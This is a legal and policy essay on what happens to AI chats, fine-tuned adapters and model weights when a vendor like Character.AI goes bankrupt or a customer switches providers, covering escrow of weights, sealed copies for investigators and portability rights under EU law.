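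In October, the states had set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract Character.AI offered bidders contained none of them. The signed version added statements by Character.AI about user consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that these expire when the sale closes. The contract also depended on a court order that would let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", protect the buyer from claims over past conversations, and impose no duties the buyer hadn't accepted.

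Such terms are common in bankruptcy, where buyers pay more if they don't inherit old lawsuits. They are harder to justify for chats, because the people most affected aren't parties to the contract and most will never read a court notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Character.AI Chat Logs for 20M Users Enter Chapter 11 Sale* quotes one of the center's lawyers, who described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". That is a fair description of what the buyer's contract asked for, but it overstates the law, since the court may have to consider whether a sale would violate other laws.

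### The request to exclude models

In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. They complained that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could pass the data to another owner without telling anyone. Citing the FTC's destruction orders, they also asked the judge to exclude some categories of sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on that data. Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that the Consumer Federation of America had also raised model deletion in a letter to the judge.

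Excluding the models from a sale would be milder than an FTC order. The models would stay with the bankrupt company, and the court could decide later whether to destroy them, retrain them or keep them as evidence. But the exclusion could still make the business nearly worthless to a buyer. Character.AI acknowledges that it trains on users' interactions, and about a tenth of its US accounts belong to registered minors. If the company mixed minors' chats into the training data for every model, excluding all affected models would leave the buyer with an app and no model to run it. The buyer could use another company's model, but users might find that their characters had changed.

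The court may be able to find out which models were trained on children's chats. According to Jones, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it kept records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. If so, the ombudsman could use those records to identify the models. The buyer would have little remedy for a false statement after the sale closes, because the statement expires. The best time to check the records is therefore before the court approves anything, and Jones argues for pausing the sale until someone has done so. The argument against a long pause is that the company loses millions every month, which could use up the money that creditors, including any injured families with claims, hope to receive.

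### The result of the auction

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports the outcome of the 1 December auction. Smirks and Pangs won the business, including the models, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Faisal puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won its licence for $20 million. If Smirks and Pangs doesn't complete the purchase, the business goes to Immersive Holdings, which bid $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close both deals around 31 December.

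In an important win for the states, the deal excludes accounts of users under 18 and their associated data from the sale. The cash price more than doubled despite this exclusion, so creditors evidently didn't need the children's chats to get a good price. Adults' chats will transfer so that users can keep their accounts and histories. The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer and says the new owner is committed to its privacy standards. Users may be unable to enforce that commitment unless the court's order or the final contract includes it.

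The announcement doesn't mention excluding models trained on minors' chats. If the court approves the sale on those terms, the buyer may receive models that learned from millions of known children's chats, even though it won't receive the chats themselves. The exclusion also covers only children whose age the company knows. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) complained in January that Character.AI's limits on minors applied only to users who reported being under 18. The account of a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 may therefore transfer to the buyer.

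The sale could also split up the evidence. To find out why a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, an investigator would need both the child's chats and the model that produced the replies. After the sale, the bankrupt company, which may soon cease to exist, would have the chats, and a buyer that wants no liability for past conversations would have the model. The court could prevent this by ordering the company to keep a sealed copy of both until the families' claims are resolved.

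### If the manufacturer's vendor fails

A business customer gets less help from these rules than a Character.AI user does. The bankruptcy code protects information that individuals provide to obtain a product or service mainly for personal, family or household use. That doesn't cover repair notes a technician writes at work, so a court could approve their sale without an ombudsman. Employees of a bankrupt company are in a similar position. Smalley reports that Google offered Spirit Airlines, which has gone out of business, $10 million for employees' personal data to train models on.

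The manufacturer has to rely on its contract and on ordinary property law. How much it can recover depends on what the vendor holds.

| What the vendor holds | What the manufacturer can probably claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Repair notes and logs | Their return, if the contract leaves ownership with the manufacturer | It needs the court's permission or the vendor's cooperation |
| Adapter that the contract gives to the manufacturer | The file | The base model may go to someone else |
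| Adapter whose ownership the contract leaves open | Possibly the file, or part of the sale price | It has to prove its interest |
| Shared model trained with permission | Nothing | It agreed to the training |
| Shared model trained without permission | Damages | It is one unsecured creditor among many |

A bankrupt vendor can sell only what it owns, so a clear ownership clause matters far more in bankruptcy than while the vendor is healthy. Even with such a clause, the manufacturer can't log in and remove its notes if the vendor objects. A bankruptcy filing automatically stops most attempts to take property from the vendor, and a customer that ignores this risks penalties. The manufacturer has to ask the court for the notes. It should also insist that the vendor delete its own copies, because otherwise the vendor could still sell them.

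OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts don't specify who owns a fine-tuned model. If a vendor with a similar contract failed, it would argue that it owned the adapter. A court can allow a sale free of an interest that is genuinely in dispute, so the manufacturer's adapter might go to the buyer, leaving the manufacturer to claim some of the price. The manufacturer would have to prove how much of a $30 million sale its adapter accounted for, and nobody knows how much that is.

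The vendor could also reject the contract, which means it stops performing and the law treats this as a breach. Some special rules protect software licensees, but in general the manufacturer would have a claim for damages. If the contract caps damages at the $200,000 the manufacturer paid in the past year, and unsecured creditors receive five cents on the dollar, it would get $10,000 for losing a system its technicians use every day.

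If the vendor broke a promise by training a shared model on the notes, the manufacturer may do better to pursue the model's buyer. Trade secret law also applies to people who should have known of the wrong, so the manufacturer should write to the vendor and every known bidder before the auction, explaining what the model learned from and why that was unlawful. The buyer would argue that it bought the model free and clear. That argument is strong against a claim about the vendor's past training, but weaker against a claim that the buyer itself kept using a secret it knew about.

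The manufacturer would have little time in any case. In the Character.AI case, the court approved the bidding rules on 4 November and objections to the sale were due by 4 p.m. on 18 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If a customer missed the deadline, the court could treat its silence as consent. If the manufacturer can't establish ownership by then, it could follow the example of Toysmart's owner and bid for its own notes, logs and adapter. Having to buy them would be galling, but it may cost less than disputing who owns them.

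## Can source-code escrow be adapted to AI models?

A manufacturer that has to bid for its own adapter in a bankruptcy auction could have arranged earlier for someone outside the vendor to hold a copy. Software customers have long made such arrangements through source-code escrow, in which a neutral third party keeps a copy of the source code for a vendor's program and releases it to the customer if the vendor stops supporting the program.

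Software vendors usually give customers object code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read, and keep the source code, which programmers write and edit. Raymond, in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, compares object code to a meal and source code to its recipe, which another chef would need if the restaurant closed. A model's weights don't match either one, because whoever holds them can run the model and train it further but can't tell from them how it came to work as it does.

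### How an escrow agreement works

The vendor, the customer and the escrow agent sign an agreement, which typically works like this:

1. The vendor deposits the source code, the documentation and instructions for building the program.
2. It updates the deposit on fixed dates or after each new release.
3. The agent checks the deposit. A basic check lists the files, while a thorough one builds a working program from them.
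4. If the vendor stops supporting the software or breaks the contract in some other serious way, the customer asks for a release.
5. The vendor can object, in which case the two sides usually go to arbitration.
6. After a release, the customer can maintain the software itself or hire someone to do it.

A dispute over release can last longer than a customer can wait. According to Escode's *The case for technology escrow*, the agent generally waits for joint instructions from both sides or an order from an arbitrator or judge. But Frost Brown Todd's *What is a source code escrow and when do I need one?* reports that, in its author's experience, a vendor that is truly failing often cooperates and signs the release. A bankruptcy trustee may be less cooperative, since a trustee's job is to get money for the creditors.

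Many deposits also turn out to be incomplete. Escode's *Enterprise escrow best practices report* states that over 76% of the deposits sent for analysis to Iron Mountain, whose escrow business has since changed owners, needed more material from the developers before anyone could build the software. Developers often forgot to include build instructions and other companies' tools. The rate for all deposits could be lower, because Iron Mountain verified only about half of them, and the customers who paid for these checks may have ordered them mainly for deposits they doubted.

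Reliable figures on how often agents release deposits are hard to find. Mezrich (2001) argued in *Source Code Escrow* that releases are so infrequent, and the useful life of software so short, that customers may not need escrow. A customer whose factory would stop without the software might reasonably disagree. But if releases are rare, few deposits are ever tested in use, which makes the thorough check more important.

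### Keeping a licence when the vendor goes bankrupt

A copy of the code does little for a customer who has lost the right to use it. American customers faced that risk after *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985). Richmond had licensed a patented process for coating metal to Lubrizol, then filed for bankruptcy and rejected the contract. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (2019) recounts that a federal appeals court held that the rejection also ended the licence, which left Lubrizol with only a claim for damages. The court acknowledged that its ruling could have a "chilling effect" on deals with firms in financial difficulty, but found nothing in the statute to protect licensees.

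Three years later, Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code through *Public Law 100-506* (1988). When a bankrupt vendor rejects a licence to intellectual property, the customer can either treat the contract as ended and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the contract. If it keeps them, the trustee must hand over the licensed material on written request, as far as the licence or a supplementary agreement provides. The trustee also must not stop the customer from getting the material from someone else. That wording suits escrow, and Raymond quotes a Senate report confirming that Congress had escrow agreements in mind.

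Section 365(n) protects the customer's rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy filing. According to the Senate report, the material must physically exist by then. If a vendor files in June, the manufacturer could claim an adapter the vendor trained in May, but not a better one trained in July.

The manufacturer would also have to keep paying royalties in full, without deducting what the vendor owes it, even though the vendor no longer has to maintain or run anything. In *In re Prize Frize* (1994), an appeals court treated a licence fee as a royalty. If the manufacturer paid a single annual fee of $200,000 for the licence and the hosting, and another court treated the whole fee as a royalty, the manufacturer would owe $200,000 a year for a system it had to host itself. The contract should therefore price the licence and the hosting separately.

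The release conditions also need care. The law firm Baker Donelson's 2026 alert, *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, recommends escrow of source code or model weights "triggered by insolvency events". Raymond considers bankruptcy a risky trigger, because the Bankruptcy Code generally overrides terms that change a contract solely because one side has gone bankrupt. A safer trigger is a specific failure by the vendor, such as not restoring the service within five days, or the rejection of the licence itself.

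Even with a good trigger, the manufacturer may still need the bankruptcy court's permission to take the deposit. Raymond describes a case from the 1980s in which a buyer ended its contract with a bankrupt computer company without asking the court, and had to pay punitive damages.

The vendor might also sell its business before anyone has settled these questions. According to Baker Donelson, customers' rights under section 365(n) generally survive such a sale. But in *Precision Industries v. Qualitech Steel* (2003), an appeals court let a sale extinguish the lease of a tenant who had failed to object, despite a similar protection for tenants. The manufacturer should object to any sale that doesn't expressly preserve its licence.

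### Customers who never had a copy

When Congress wrote section 365(n), customers mostly ran software on their own machines, but the manufacturer only sends questions to the vendor's servers. Frost Brown Todd's *Maximizing Bankruptcy Protection in Software and SaaS Agreements* notes that neither the Bankruptcy Code nor the case law settles whether a contract for a hosted service is a licence. Baker Donelson thinks a licence to weights the vendor protects as trade secrets probably qualifies for protection under section 365(n), while a contract for access may not.

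A later Supreme Court case, *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019), helps customers whose contracts fall outside section 365(n). As SCOTUSblog explains, the court held that rejecting a contract breaches it but doesn't rescind it, so a bankrupt company can't use rejection to take back rights it has already granted. But the manufacturer might keep only the right to use a service that nobody has to run.

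Frost Brown Todd suggests drafting the contract as a licence to intellectual property and offers sample wording. The sample calls the licence "revocable", a word the manufacturer should strike out because the right has to survive the vendor's failure. A court may also disregard the label "licence" if the customer only ever receives access. The manufacturer would have a better argument if the contract licensed it from the start to copy and run the weights, and if an escrow agent held them.

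Escrow firms adapted to hosted software by expanding what is deposited. Morgan Lewis (2014) advised customers of hosted systems to consider getting both source code and object code, since they have neither. According to Grey Matter, NCC Group's service for hosted software covers whatever someone would need to access, restore or build the application. Frost Brown Todd goes further and recommends that the escrow agent maintain a mirror of the service that can take over quickly. A mirror is closest to what a customer needs, but someone has to pay for servers that may never be used.

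Financial regulators have made such planning routine for banks. In *Outsourcing and third party risk management*, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks and insurers to maintain and test an exit plan for every material outsourcing arrangement. The plan has to cover a "stressed exit", for example after a supplier becomes insolvent. The PRA doesn't prescribe a method, but it tells firms to consider temporary measures, such as escrow, that keep a service running while they move. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires tested exit plans for technology that supports critical functions. Contracts for these services have to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing them. An insolvent supplier may be unable to do that. Escrow could then help keep the service running, though the act doesn't require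 it.

The manufacturer has no such duty, but if its vendor also sells to banks, the vendor may already keep a deposit and could add the manufacturer as a beneficiary. The PRA also commends insurers that planned to act together if a shared supplier failed. Customers of the same model could do likewise and split the cost of running one released copy.

### A deposit the manufacturer could use

Suppose the vendor's diagnostic system consists of an open base model with 70 billion weights and an adapter trained on the manufacturer's repair notes. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the base model takes up 140 gigabytes. If it has 80 layers, and a rank-16 adapter modifies two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 in each, the adapter has

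80 × 2 × 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 41,943,040 weights

and takes up about 84 megabytes, or roughly a 1,700th as much. Over a one-gigabit connection, the vendor could upload the base model in about 19 minutes and the adapter in under a second. It needs to deposit the base model only once.

| Item | Why the manufacturer needs it | How the agent can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights, or a right to them | The adapter works properly only with the version the vendor trained it on | Compare the files with the developer's originals |
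| Adapter | It holds what training drew from the repair notes | Load it onto the base model |
| Tokeniser | It converts text into the numbered tokens that the model learned | Convert sample notes and compare the numbers with the live system's |
| Serving code | It loads the model and controls how it picks each token | Start it on a clean machine without the vendor's help |
| System prompts | They contain the vendor's standing instructions to the model | Compare them with a logged request |
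| Search index | It supplies passages from the repair handbook | Run sample searches |
| Test set | It shows whether the rebuilt system works like the original | Run it on both systems |
| Training record | It lets another firm train a replacement | Look for every file and setting it lists |

The search index is easy to deposit incorrectly. The embedding model that converted its passages also has to convert each new question. If the vendor leaves that model out, the manufacturer will have an index it can't search and will need to rebuild it from the original passages.

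The test set could contain 200 past faults with known causes. If the live system diagnoses 170 correctly and the rebuilt one 168, the deposit is probably complete, since processors differ slightly in how they round numbers, which can change a few answers. A score of 110 for the rebuilt system would suggest that something important is missing or doesn't match. The agent should run this test whenever the vendor changes the adapter, the prompts or the serving code, because components that work separately can fail together.

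### What escrow firms sell for AI

Several escrow firms now offer to hold AI systems. Codekeeper's *AI Escrow* describes daily copies of models, agents, prompts and workflows, and a monthly check that records which of the agreed parts are present. This check should catch a missing adapter, but may not catch one made for a different base model. Under the Escrow Pro plan, Codekeeper's AI agents also rebuild the system on request, which is a much better test. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* warns that standard escrow agreements don't typically cover weights, training data or prompt libraries, so a customer with an older agreement should check what it includes.

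Codekeeper also maps the processors and data services that the live system depends on. Codekeeper's *Builder.ai collapse* advertises a service that keeps making the necessary payments after a vendor fails, so the system can run for up to 90 days while the customer moves elsewhere. This could be worth more to the manufacturer than the files, because the manufacturer might need weeks to set up its own servers. But it works only if the cloud company and any developer that hosts the base model agree to continue.

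Almost all the claims about demand for AI escrow come from companies that stand to profit from it. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?*, written by an escrow firm, concludes that escrow is increasingly necessary. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) promises to protect model weights and names vendor insolvency as a possible trigger for release, so Raymond's warning applies to it. Courts have given little guidance. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) finds virtually no bankruptcy cases about AI assets, and the best-known one, involving the app-building company Builder.ai, focused more on alleged fraud. A manufacturer that buys AI escrow today is therefore relying on a law about older kinds of intellectual property.

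### Where the comparison with source code strains

A traditional software vendor usually owns most of what it deposits, but an AI vendor often doesn't. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, describes companies that control the fine-tuning of a closed model owned by another firm, and others that can only access a model through the internet. A vendor that fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's service has no right to download the result, so it could deposit only its training files, settings, prompts and tests.

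An open base model largely avoids this problem, provided its licence lets the agent and the manufacturer hold copies. If the developer keeps the base model secret, it has to join the arrangement. The developer could deposit its weights with the agent, but it would more likely agree to host the old version for the manufacturer if the vendor fails, because it would not have to hand over the weights.

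The manufacturer should get this promise directly from the developer. Morgan Lewis explains that federal courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep a licence that it couldn't transfer without the licensor's permission. In the circuit that includes Delaware, where many companies file, the company can't keep the licence even if it doesn't intend to transfer it. A vendor that hoped to recover could therefore lose its base model, and the manufacturer would lose the use of its adapter.

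Weights are also a tempting target for thieves, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them almost immediately, whereas stolen source code may take months to understand. An agent that held many vendors' models would be an especially valuable target. Codekeeper encrypts its deposits, but a vendor with valuable secret weights could also store the encrypted files with one company and the key with another. A key can also be split among three holders so that any two can restore it. The agent would have to test the deposit before sealing it, because it couldn't test encrypted files without the key. These precautions also benefit the manufacturer, because its adapter may have memorised some of the repair notes.

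Models also go out of date quickly, which strengthens Mezrich's argument that short-lived software may not need escrow. Still, last year's model can diagnose this year's pumps while the manufacturer looks for a replacement. For the longer term, it may do better to train a new adapter on a newer model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight per token. For 70 billion weights and 50 million tokens of repair notes, that is

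6 × 70 billion × 50 million = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ calculations

A modern processor performing 400 trillion calculations a second could do this in about 15 hours. Even several passes over the notes would cost only a few hundred dollars of computing time. After a year, the cleaned notes, the test set and the training record may therefore be worth more than the weights.

Running a released model costs more than storing it. A 140-gigabyte model doesn't fit on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the manufacturer would need at least two. At $3 per processor per hour, two would cost about $4,300 a month, which a mid-sized manufacturer could afford. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 of them and cost about $54,000 a month. Rounding each weight to four bits would cut the memory needed by three quarters, but might change some diagnoses. The agreement should name a hosting company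 that has already run the deposit once.

### Sealed copies for investigators

A customer whose vendor has failed wants the latest working version of the model, but an investigator looking into the burst pump needs the version that classified the pump as sound. The vendor may have updated the model several times since then. An escrow agent could keep old versions for investigators, under different rules for access than those for the latest version.

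The vendor would deposit the complete set of files with each release, and the agent would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The live system would log the same code with every answer. After an accident, an investigator could use the logged code to find the matching copy and rerun the technician's question on it with the same retrieved passages and settings.

A single rerun proves little, because models usually pick their words partly at random. If the model wrongly reports that the pump is sound in 97 of 100 reruns, the cause probably lies in the model or in the information it received. If it does so in only three, the technician happened to get a rare wrong answer. The investigator could then remove the adapter, swap a passage or correct a sensor reading, and see which change leads to the right diagnosis.

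The hash shows that nobody has altered the copy since the vendor deposited it, but a dishonest vendor could have deposited one version and run another. The agent can make this harder by rerunning a sample of each day's logged questions on the sealed copy. If the answers differ far more than chance would explain, the agent should ask the vendor why.

The storage needed depends on how the vendor trains. A year of weekly adapters for the 70-billion-weight model would take about 4.4 gigabytes, plus one copy of the base. A shared model of that size would need 7.3 terabytes if the vendor retrained all its weights weekly, and 204 terabytes if it released four versions a day. The agent would also need snapshots of the search index, because an investigator who had the right weights but used the current repair handbook might get a different answer.

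The escrow agreement could let a court, a regulator or an independent investigator open a copy of the files after a serious accident. Neither the vendor nor the manufacturer should be able to block this alone, since either may be at fault. Investigators could work on the escrow agent's machines and take away only the results, which should ease a developer's fear of theft. The manufacturer should have the right to pay the agent's fees if the vendor stops, so that the evidence outlasts the vendor.

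Sealed copies conflict with promises to delete. If the manufacturer leaves and the vendor erases the manufacturer's adapter, the escrow agent still has a copy. European privacy law lets companies keep personal data they need for legal claims, but this hardly justifies keeping every version forever. A sensible agreement would have the agent destroy each copy once the deadline for claims has passed, unless someone has reported an accident.

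Some developers already keep old models themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The saved weights would make an investigation possible, but Anthropic would decide who could use them. An outside escrow agent could keep a model available even after its developer failed. That would help in a case like Character.AI's, where the children's chats and the models that answered them may soon have different owners.

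## Can a departing customer take the learning along?

Escrow helps when a vendor fails, but customers more often leave a healthy vendor for a better model or a lower price. The manufacturer would want to take its data (the repair notes and interaction logs), which is easy to move. It would also want its settings and memory, such as system prompts, access rights and stored notes on how its technicians work. These are mostly text, so they can move too, though another model may respond to them differently. Finally, it would want the learned changes in its adapter or fine-tuned copy, but these normally need the base model, which stays with the vendor.

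Brown calls this last problem "knowledge portability" and thinks it may be stranger than the data portability that occupied lawyers in the cloud-computing era. Some companies still struggle with data portability, and Brown cites a Deloitte account of businesses that face new charges or restrictions when they seek their own records for AI projects. One company had negotiated strong access rights years earlier and came to regard them as extraordinarily valuable.

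### What a person can take

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and give it to another company. They can ask for a direct transfer where technically feasible. The right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract. Only individuals have this right, so Meier, the technician named in the repair notes, can use it but the manufacturer can't.

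Under guidelines that the EU's privacy authorities adopted in 2017, the data a person has "provided" includes both what they type into a form and what a service records while they use it, such as their search history or the heart rate from a fitness tracker. It excludes what the company infers from that data through its own analysis, such as a credit score, so the company needn't hand those inferences to a competitor. However, much of what makes an AI service seem to know its user comes from such inferences.

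If Meier has a personal chatbot account, his prompts, uploads and ratings are portable. It is less certain that the chatbot's answers are, since he didn't write them, but vendors' export files generally include them. A stored memory is portable if he dictated it, for example by telling the chatbot that he works on pumps. It is not portable if the system inferred it, for example by concluding from months of chats that he dislikes long explanations. The exclusion is mainly an inconvenience, because the right of access under Article 15 also covers inferences, so he can ask to see the memory and paste it into another chatbot. Neither portability nor the right of access entitles him to a model that learned from his chats.

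Meier has fewer rights at work. His employer is the controller of the repair notes and probably relies on legitimate interest, which Article 20 doesn't cover. The article also protects the rights of others, including trade secrets, so Meier couldn't use it to take the manufacturer's notes to a rival.

The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further, but it binds only "gatekeepers", very large platform companies such as Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft. They must give users a free and effective way to move the data that the users provided or generated through their activity, including continuous, real-time access to it. Users can authorise another company to collect this data. Business users get similar access to data that they and their customers generate on the platform, but access to personal data requires the customers' consent.

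These duties apply only to the gatekeeper services that the European Commission has designated. The act doesn't list generative AI as a separate category, so a chatbot is covered only if it is part of a designated service or if the Commission designates it under a listed category, such as virtual assistants. A vendor that isn't a gatekeeper doesn't have these duties, however many people use its chatbot.

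### Moving memories between chatbots

Competition for users has probably done more than either law to make memories portable. In October 2025, Anthropic added ways to import memories into Claude and export them, and in March 2026 it released a simpler import tool. Google released an import tool for Gemini the same month.

The usual method is crude copying and pasting. The user pastes a prompt from the new service into the old chatbot, which writes out what it has stored about the user. The user then pastes that text into the new service, which turns it into memories. Google's tool also accepts an archive of old chats.

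The old model generates the list from its stored memories, so it may omit some or invent others. The list doesn't include connected tools, their permissions, or the software that chose which memories to put into each prompt. It also can't transfer anything the old vendor's shared model learned from the user's ratings. Even a perfect copy can produce different results, because one model may respond to "prefers short answers" with a sentence and another with three paragraphs.

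These tools would be of limited use to the manufacturer because they move one person's memories at a time. An imported summary also wouldn't replace the logs, which an investigator would still need after an accident.

### The Data Act's timetable for leaving

Companies have rights of their own under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. Its switching rules cover "data processing services", roughly cloud services, provided to customers in the EU, including those on free plans, wherever the provider is based.

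A departing customer can take exportable data and digital assets. The official text on EUR-Lex defines "exportable data" as input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service has "directly or indirectly generated, or cogenerated". The definition excludes trade secrets of the provider or a third party, and anything protected by intellectual property rights. "Digital assets" are elements in digital form, including applications, that the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the old provider. They can include security settings, access rights and containers, which are software packaged to run on another machine.

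The repair notes, prompts, answers and corrections are therefore exportable data, as is a system prompt that the manufacturer wrote. Much of Brown's customer-specific knowledge layer, such as classifications of the manufacturer's documents, arguably qualifies as data that the manufacturer's use of the service indirectly generated. The vendor could object that its classification method is secret, but a secret method wouldn't necessarily make every label secret.

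Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, a law firm's annotated edition of the switching rules, sets out the stages that every contract must provide for. If each stage lasted as long as the rules normally allow, or the minimum in the case of retrieval, the manufacturer's departure would look like this:

| Stage | Limit | If the manufacturer gives notice on 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At most two months | Ends on 1 May |
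| Transition, with the old service still running | At most 30 days | Ends on 31 May |
| Retrieval of anything left behind | At least 30 days | Ends on 30 June |
| Erasure | After retrieval, if the switch has succeeded | From 1 July |

If a provider can't finish the transition in 30 days for technical reasons, it has to notify the customer within 14 working days of the request, justify the delay and propose a transition period of no more than seven months. The customer may extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. The manufacturer could use the extra time to run both systems on the same faults and compare their diagnoses. The manufacturer can also agree on a later date for erasure, and should do so if anyone might still need the old logs as evidence.

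Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge for switching, but no more than the costs directly linked to it. From then on, they may not charge for it at all. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that ordinary service fees and a customer's own migration costs remain. Providers may also charge for help beyond their legal duties and, at cost, for regularly sending data to a second provider that the customer uses alongside them. The manufacturer's largest expense would probably be rebuilding and testing its diagnostic system, and the ban doesn't cover that work.

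The old provider doesn't have to do that rebuilding. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers and storage, have to help customers achieve "functional equivalence", meaning comparable results from the same input at the new provider. Other providers must offer open interfaces free of charge and export the data in a machine-readable format. Orrick's *The Updated EU Data Act FAQs* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidance confirms this limit. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4 22 gennaio 2026* (2026) says it doesn't represent the Commission's official position, so the guidance has little legal weight.

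Providers of custom-built services have lighter duties. If a provider built most of a service's main features for one customer and doesn't sell the service widely, it may still charge for switching, but it must let the customer take its data. Adding an adapter to a standard product shouldn't qualify, because the vendor sells the same fine-tuning service to everyone. Test versions offered for a limited time are exempt from all the switching rules. In either case, before the customer signs, the provider must explain which duties don't apply.

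Some AI vendors will argue that they aren't cloud providers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, lawyers disagree about whether to look at the underlying infrastructure or at what the customer buys, and the answer may decide whether many software services are covered. A company that rents out computers for fine-tuning looks like a cloud provider on either view. A company that sells pump diagnoses through a website could say that it sells diagnoses and only uses a cloud to produce them.

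### Does the vendor have to hand over an adapter?

The Data Act doesn't mention adapters, and the question seems untested in court. The manufacturer would first argue that the adapter is "indirectly generated, or cogenerated" data, because it uploaded the notes and ordered the training, and the service produced the file. The exclusion for secrets protects those of the provider and third parties, but the valuable information in this file came from the manufacturer. Weights probably aren't protected by copyright either. The rules are also meant to stop providers from making it hard to leave, and a provider that keeps the adapter is clearly making it hard.

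The vendor would reply that "output data" means the answers the system gives, not a component that helps produce them. The act also lets providers withhold data specific to the internal functioning of their service if exporting it could expose their trade secrets. The sizes of an adapter's matrices can reveal the sizes of the matrices in a secret base model, and the number of matrices in the adapter indicates how many layers the model has. The vendor might also have spent years working out how to train good adapters, and a competitor could learn from the results.

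The adapter doesn't qualify as a digital asset if the manufacturer's right to use it comes only from the vendor's contract, because the act's definition requires a right independent of that contract. The act also doesn't require providers to transfer digital assets that are their trade secrets. The manufacturer could argue that a clause giving it ownership of the adapter creates the independent right, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts have no such clause.

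The manufacturer has the better argument when the base model is open. That model's layers are already public, so the adapter reveals nothing secret about them, and the manufacturer can run the base model under its developer's licence without the old vendor. The vendor's training method may still be secret, but a finished adapter reveals little about it. When the base model is closed, the vendor has a stronger argument, and the adapter would be less useful to the manufacturer because the act doesn't require the vendor to hand over the base model. A fully fine-tuned copy of a closed model contains the developer's weights, so the vendor could almost certainly refuse to hand it over.

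The exemption for trade secrets must not "impede or delay" switching. This probably means that a vendor may withhold the adapter but can't use a dispute about it to delay the rest of the switch. A broader reading would defeat the exemption whenever the withheld item was important, which can't be what legislators intended. The contract must also list exhaustively what customers can take and which internal data they can't. The manufacturer should check those lists for adapters before signing.

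A proposal from the European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for law reform, would make the outcome clearer. *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* criticises both definitions and suggests merging them into "customer's data". The merged definition would include data that a customer generates on the provider's infrastructure using what it uploaded, which describes an adapter well. It would also cover data about the customer's use that the customer could reasonably expect to export.

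### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, still under negotiation, would amend the Data Act as well as the GDPR. According to Greenberg Traurig's July analysis, the Council's draft would exempt two groups of older contracts from most of the switching rules, provided the parties signed by 12 September 2025 and the service isn't basic infrastructure. One group covers services whose features the provider mostly adapted to a particular customer. The other covers all services from small and medium-sized providers and from somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that custom-made services would be exempt because their contracts often took long negotiations and would be expensive to reopen.

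Many specialised AI vendors are small, so the second exemption could matter more to the manufacturer than the first. If it signed a five-year contract with a start-up in June 2025, it might have to wait until 2030 for the full right to switch. The limits on switching charges would still apply. The draft would also expressly allow proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, even when the vendor can no longer charge for the switch itself.

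The draft doesn't settle which services count as data processing services, so the adapter question stays open too. The Commission has also prepared standard clauses for cloud contracts. Eubelius' *The EU's Data Union pivot* describes the clauses as adopted, while the European Law Institute cites a draft, but both say they aren't binding. A customer can still propose them as a starting point, just as it could borrow GSA's wording on exporting data.

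### When the base model is retired

A few services avoid the legal argument by letting customers download what they have trained. Together AI, which hosts open models, does this, and so does Thinking Machines Lab for the open models it lists. Thinking Machines Lab's clause covers only models that existed when the company last revised its terms, on 10 January 2026, so it excludes a model published that spring unless the company agrees otherwise. Under the terms, the company "may permit" downloads but doesn't have to, and it can remove any model from its service at any time. The manufacturer should therefore download its adapter and the base model as soon as training finishes, rather than wait until it decides to leave.

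A customer that can't download the model has to watch the vendor's retirement dates. GPT-4.1 retires on 14 January 2027, and models fine-tuned from it normally retire the same day. If the manufacturer had such a model and gave two months' notice under the Data Act on 5 December 2026, the notice would run until 5 February, and the model would disappear three weeks before the transition period began. The manufacturer could take out its data without switching charges from 12 January, but two days later it would lose what the model had learned from that data.

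During a transition, the provider has to keep supplying the service under the contract. The manufacturer could argue that this includes its fine-tuned model. But if the contract allows the provider to retire models on notice, the provider can probably retire this one on the announced date without breaching its duty. The parties could avoid this dispute by negotiating a hosting period that lasts until the manufacturer has tested a replacement.

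### Training a replacement

The most dependable way to move the learning is for the manufacturer to fine-tune the new vendor's model on the notes and corrections it has kept, then check the result against past faults whose causes are known. Fine-tuning on a collection of this size takes little computation. Most of the work is testing, because settings that suited the old base model may not suit the new one. Retraining also lets the manufacturer leave out records it should no longer use, such as those of a technician who has objected. It may also have to leave out the old model's answers because of the vendors' bans on training with outputs.

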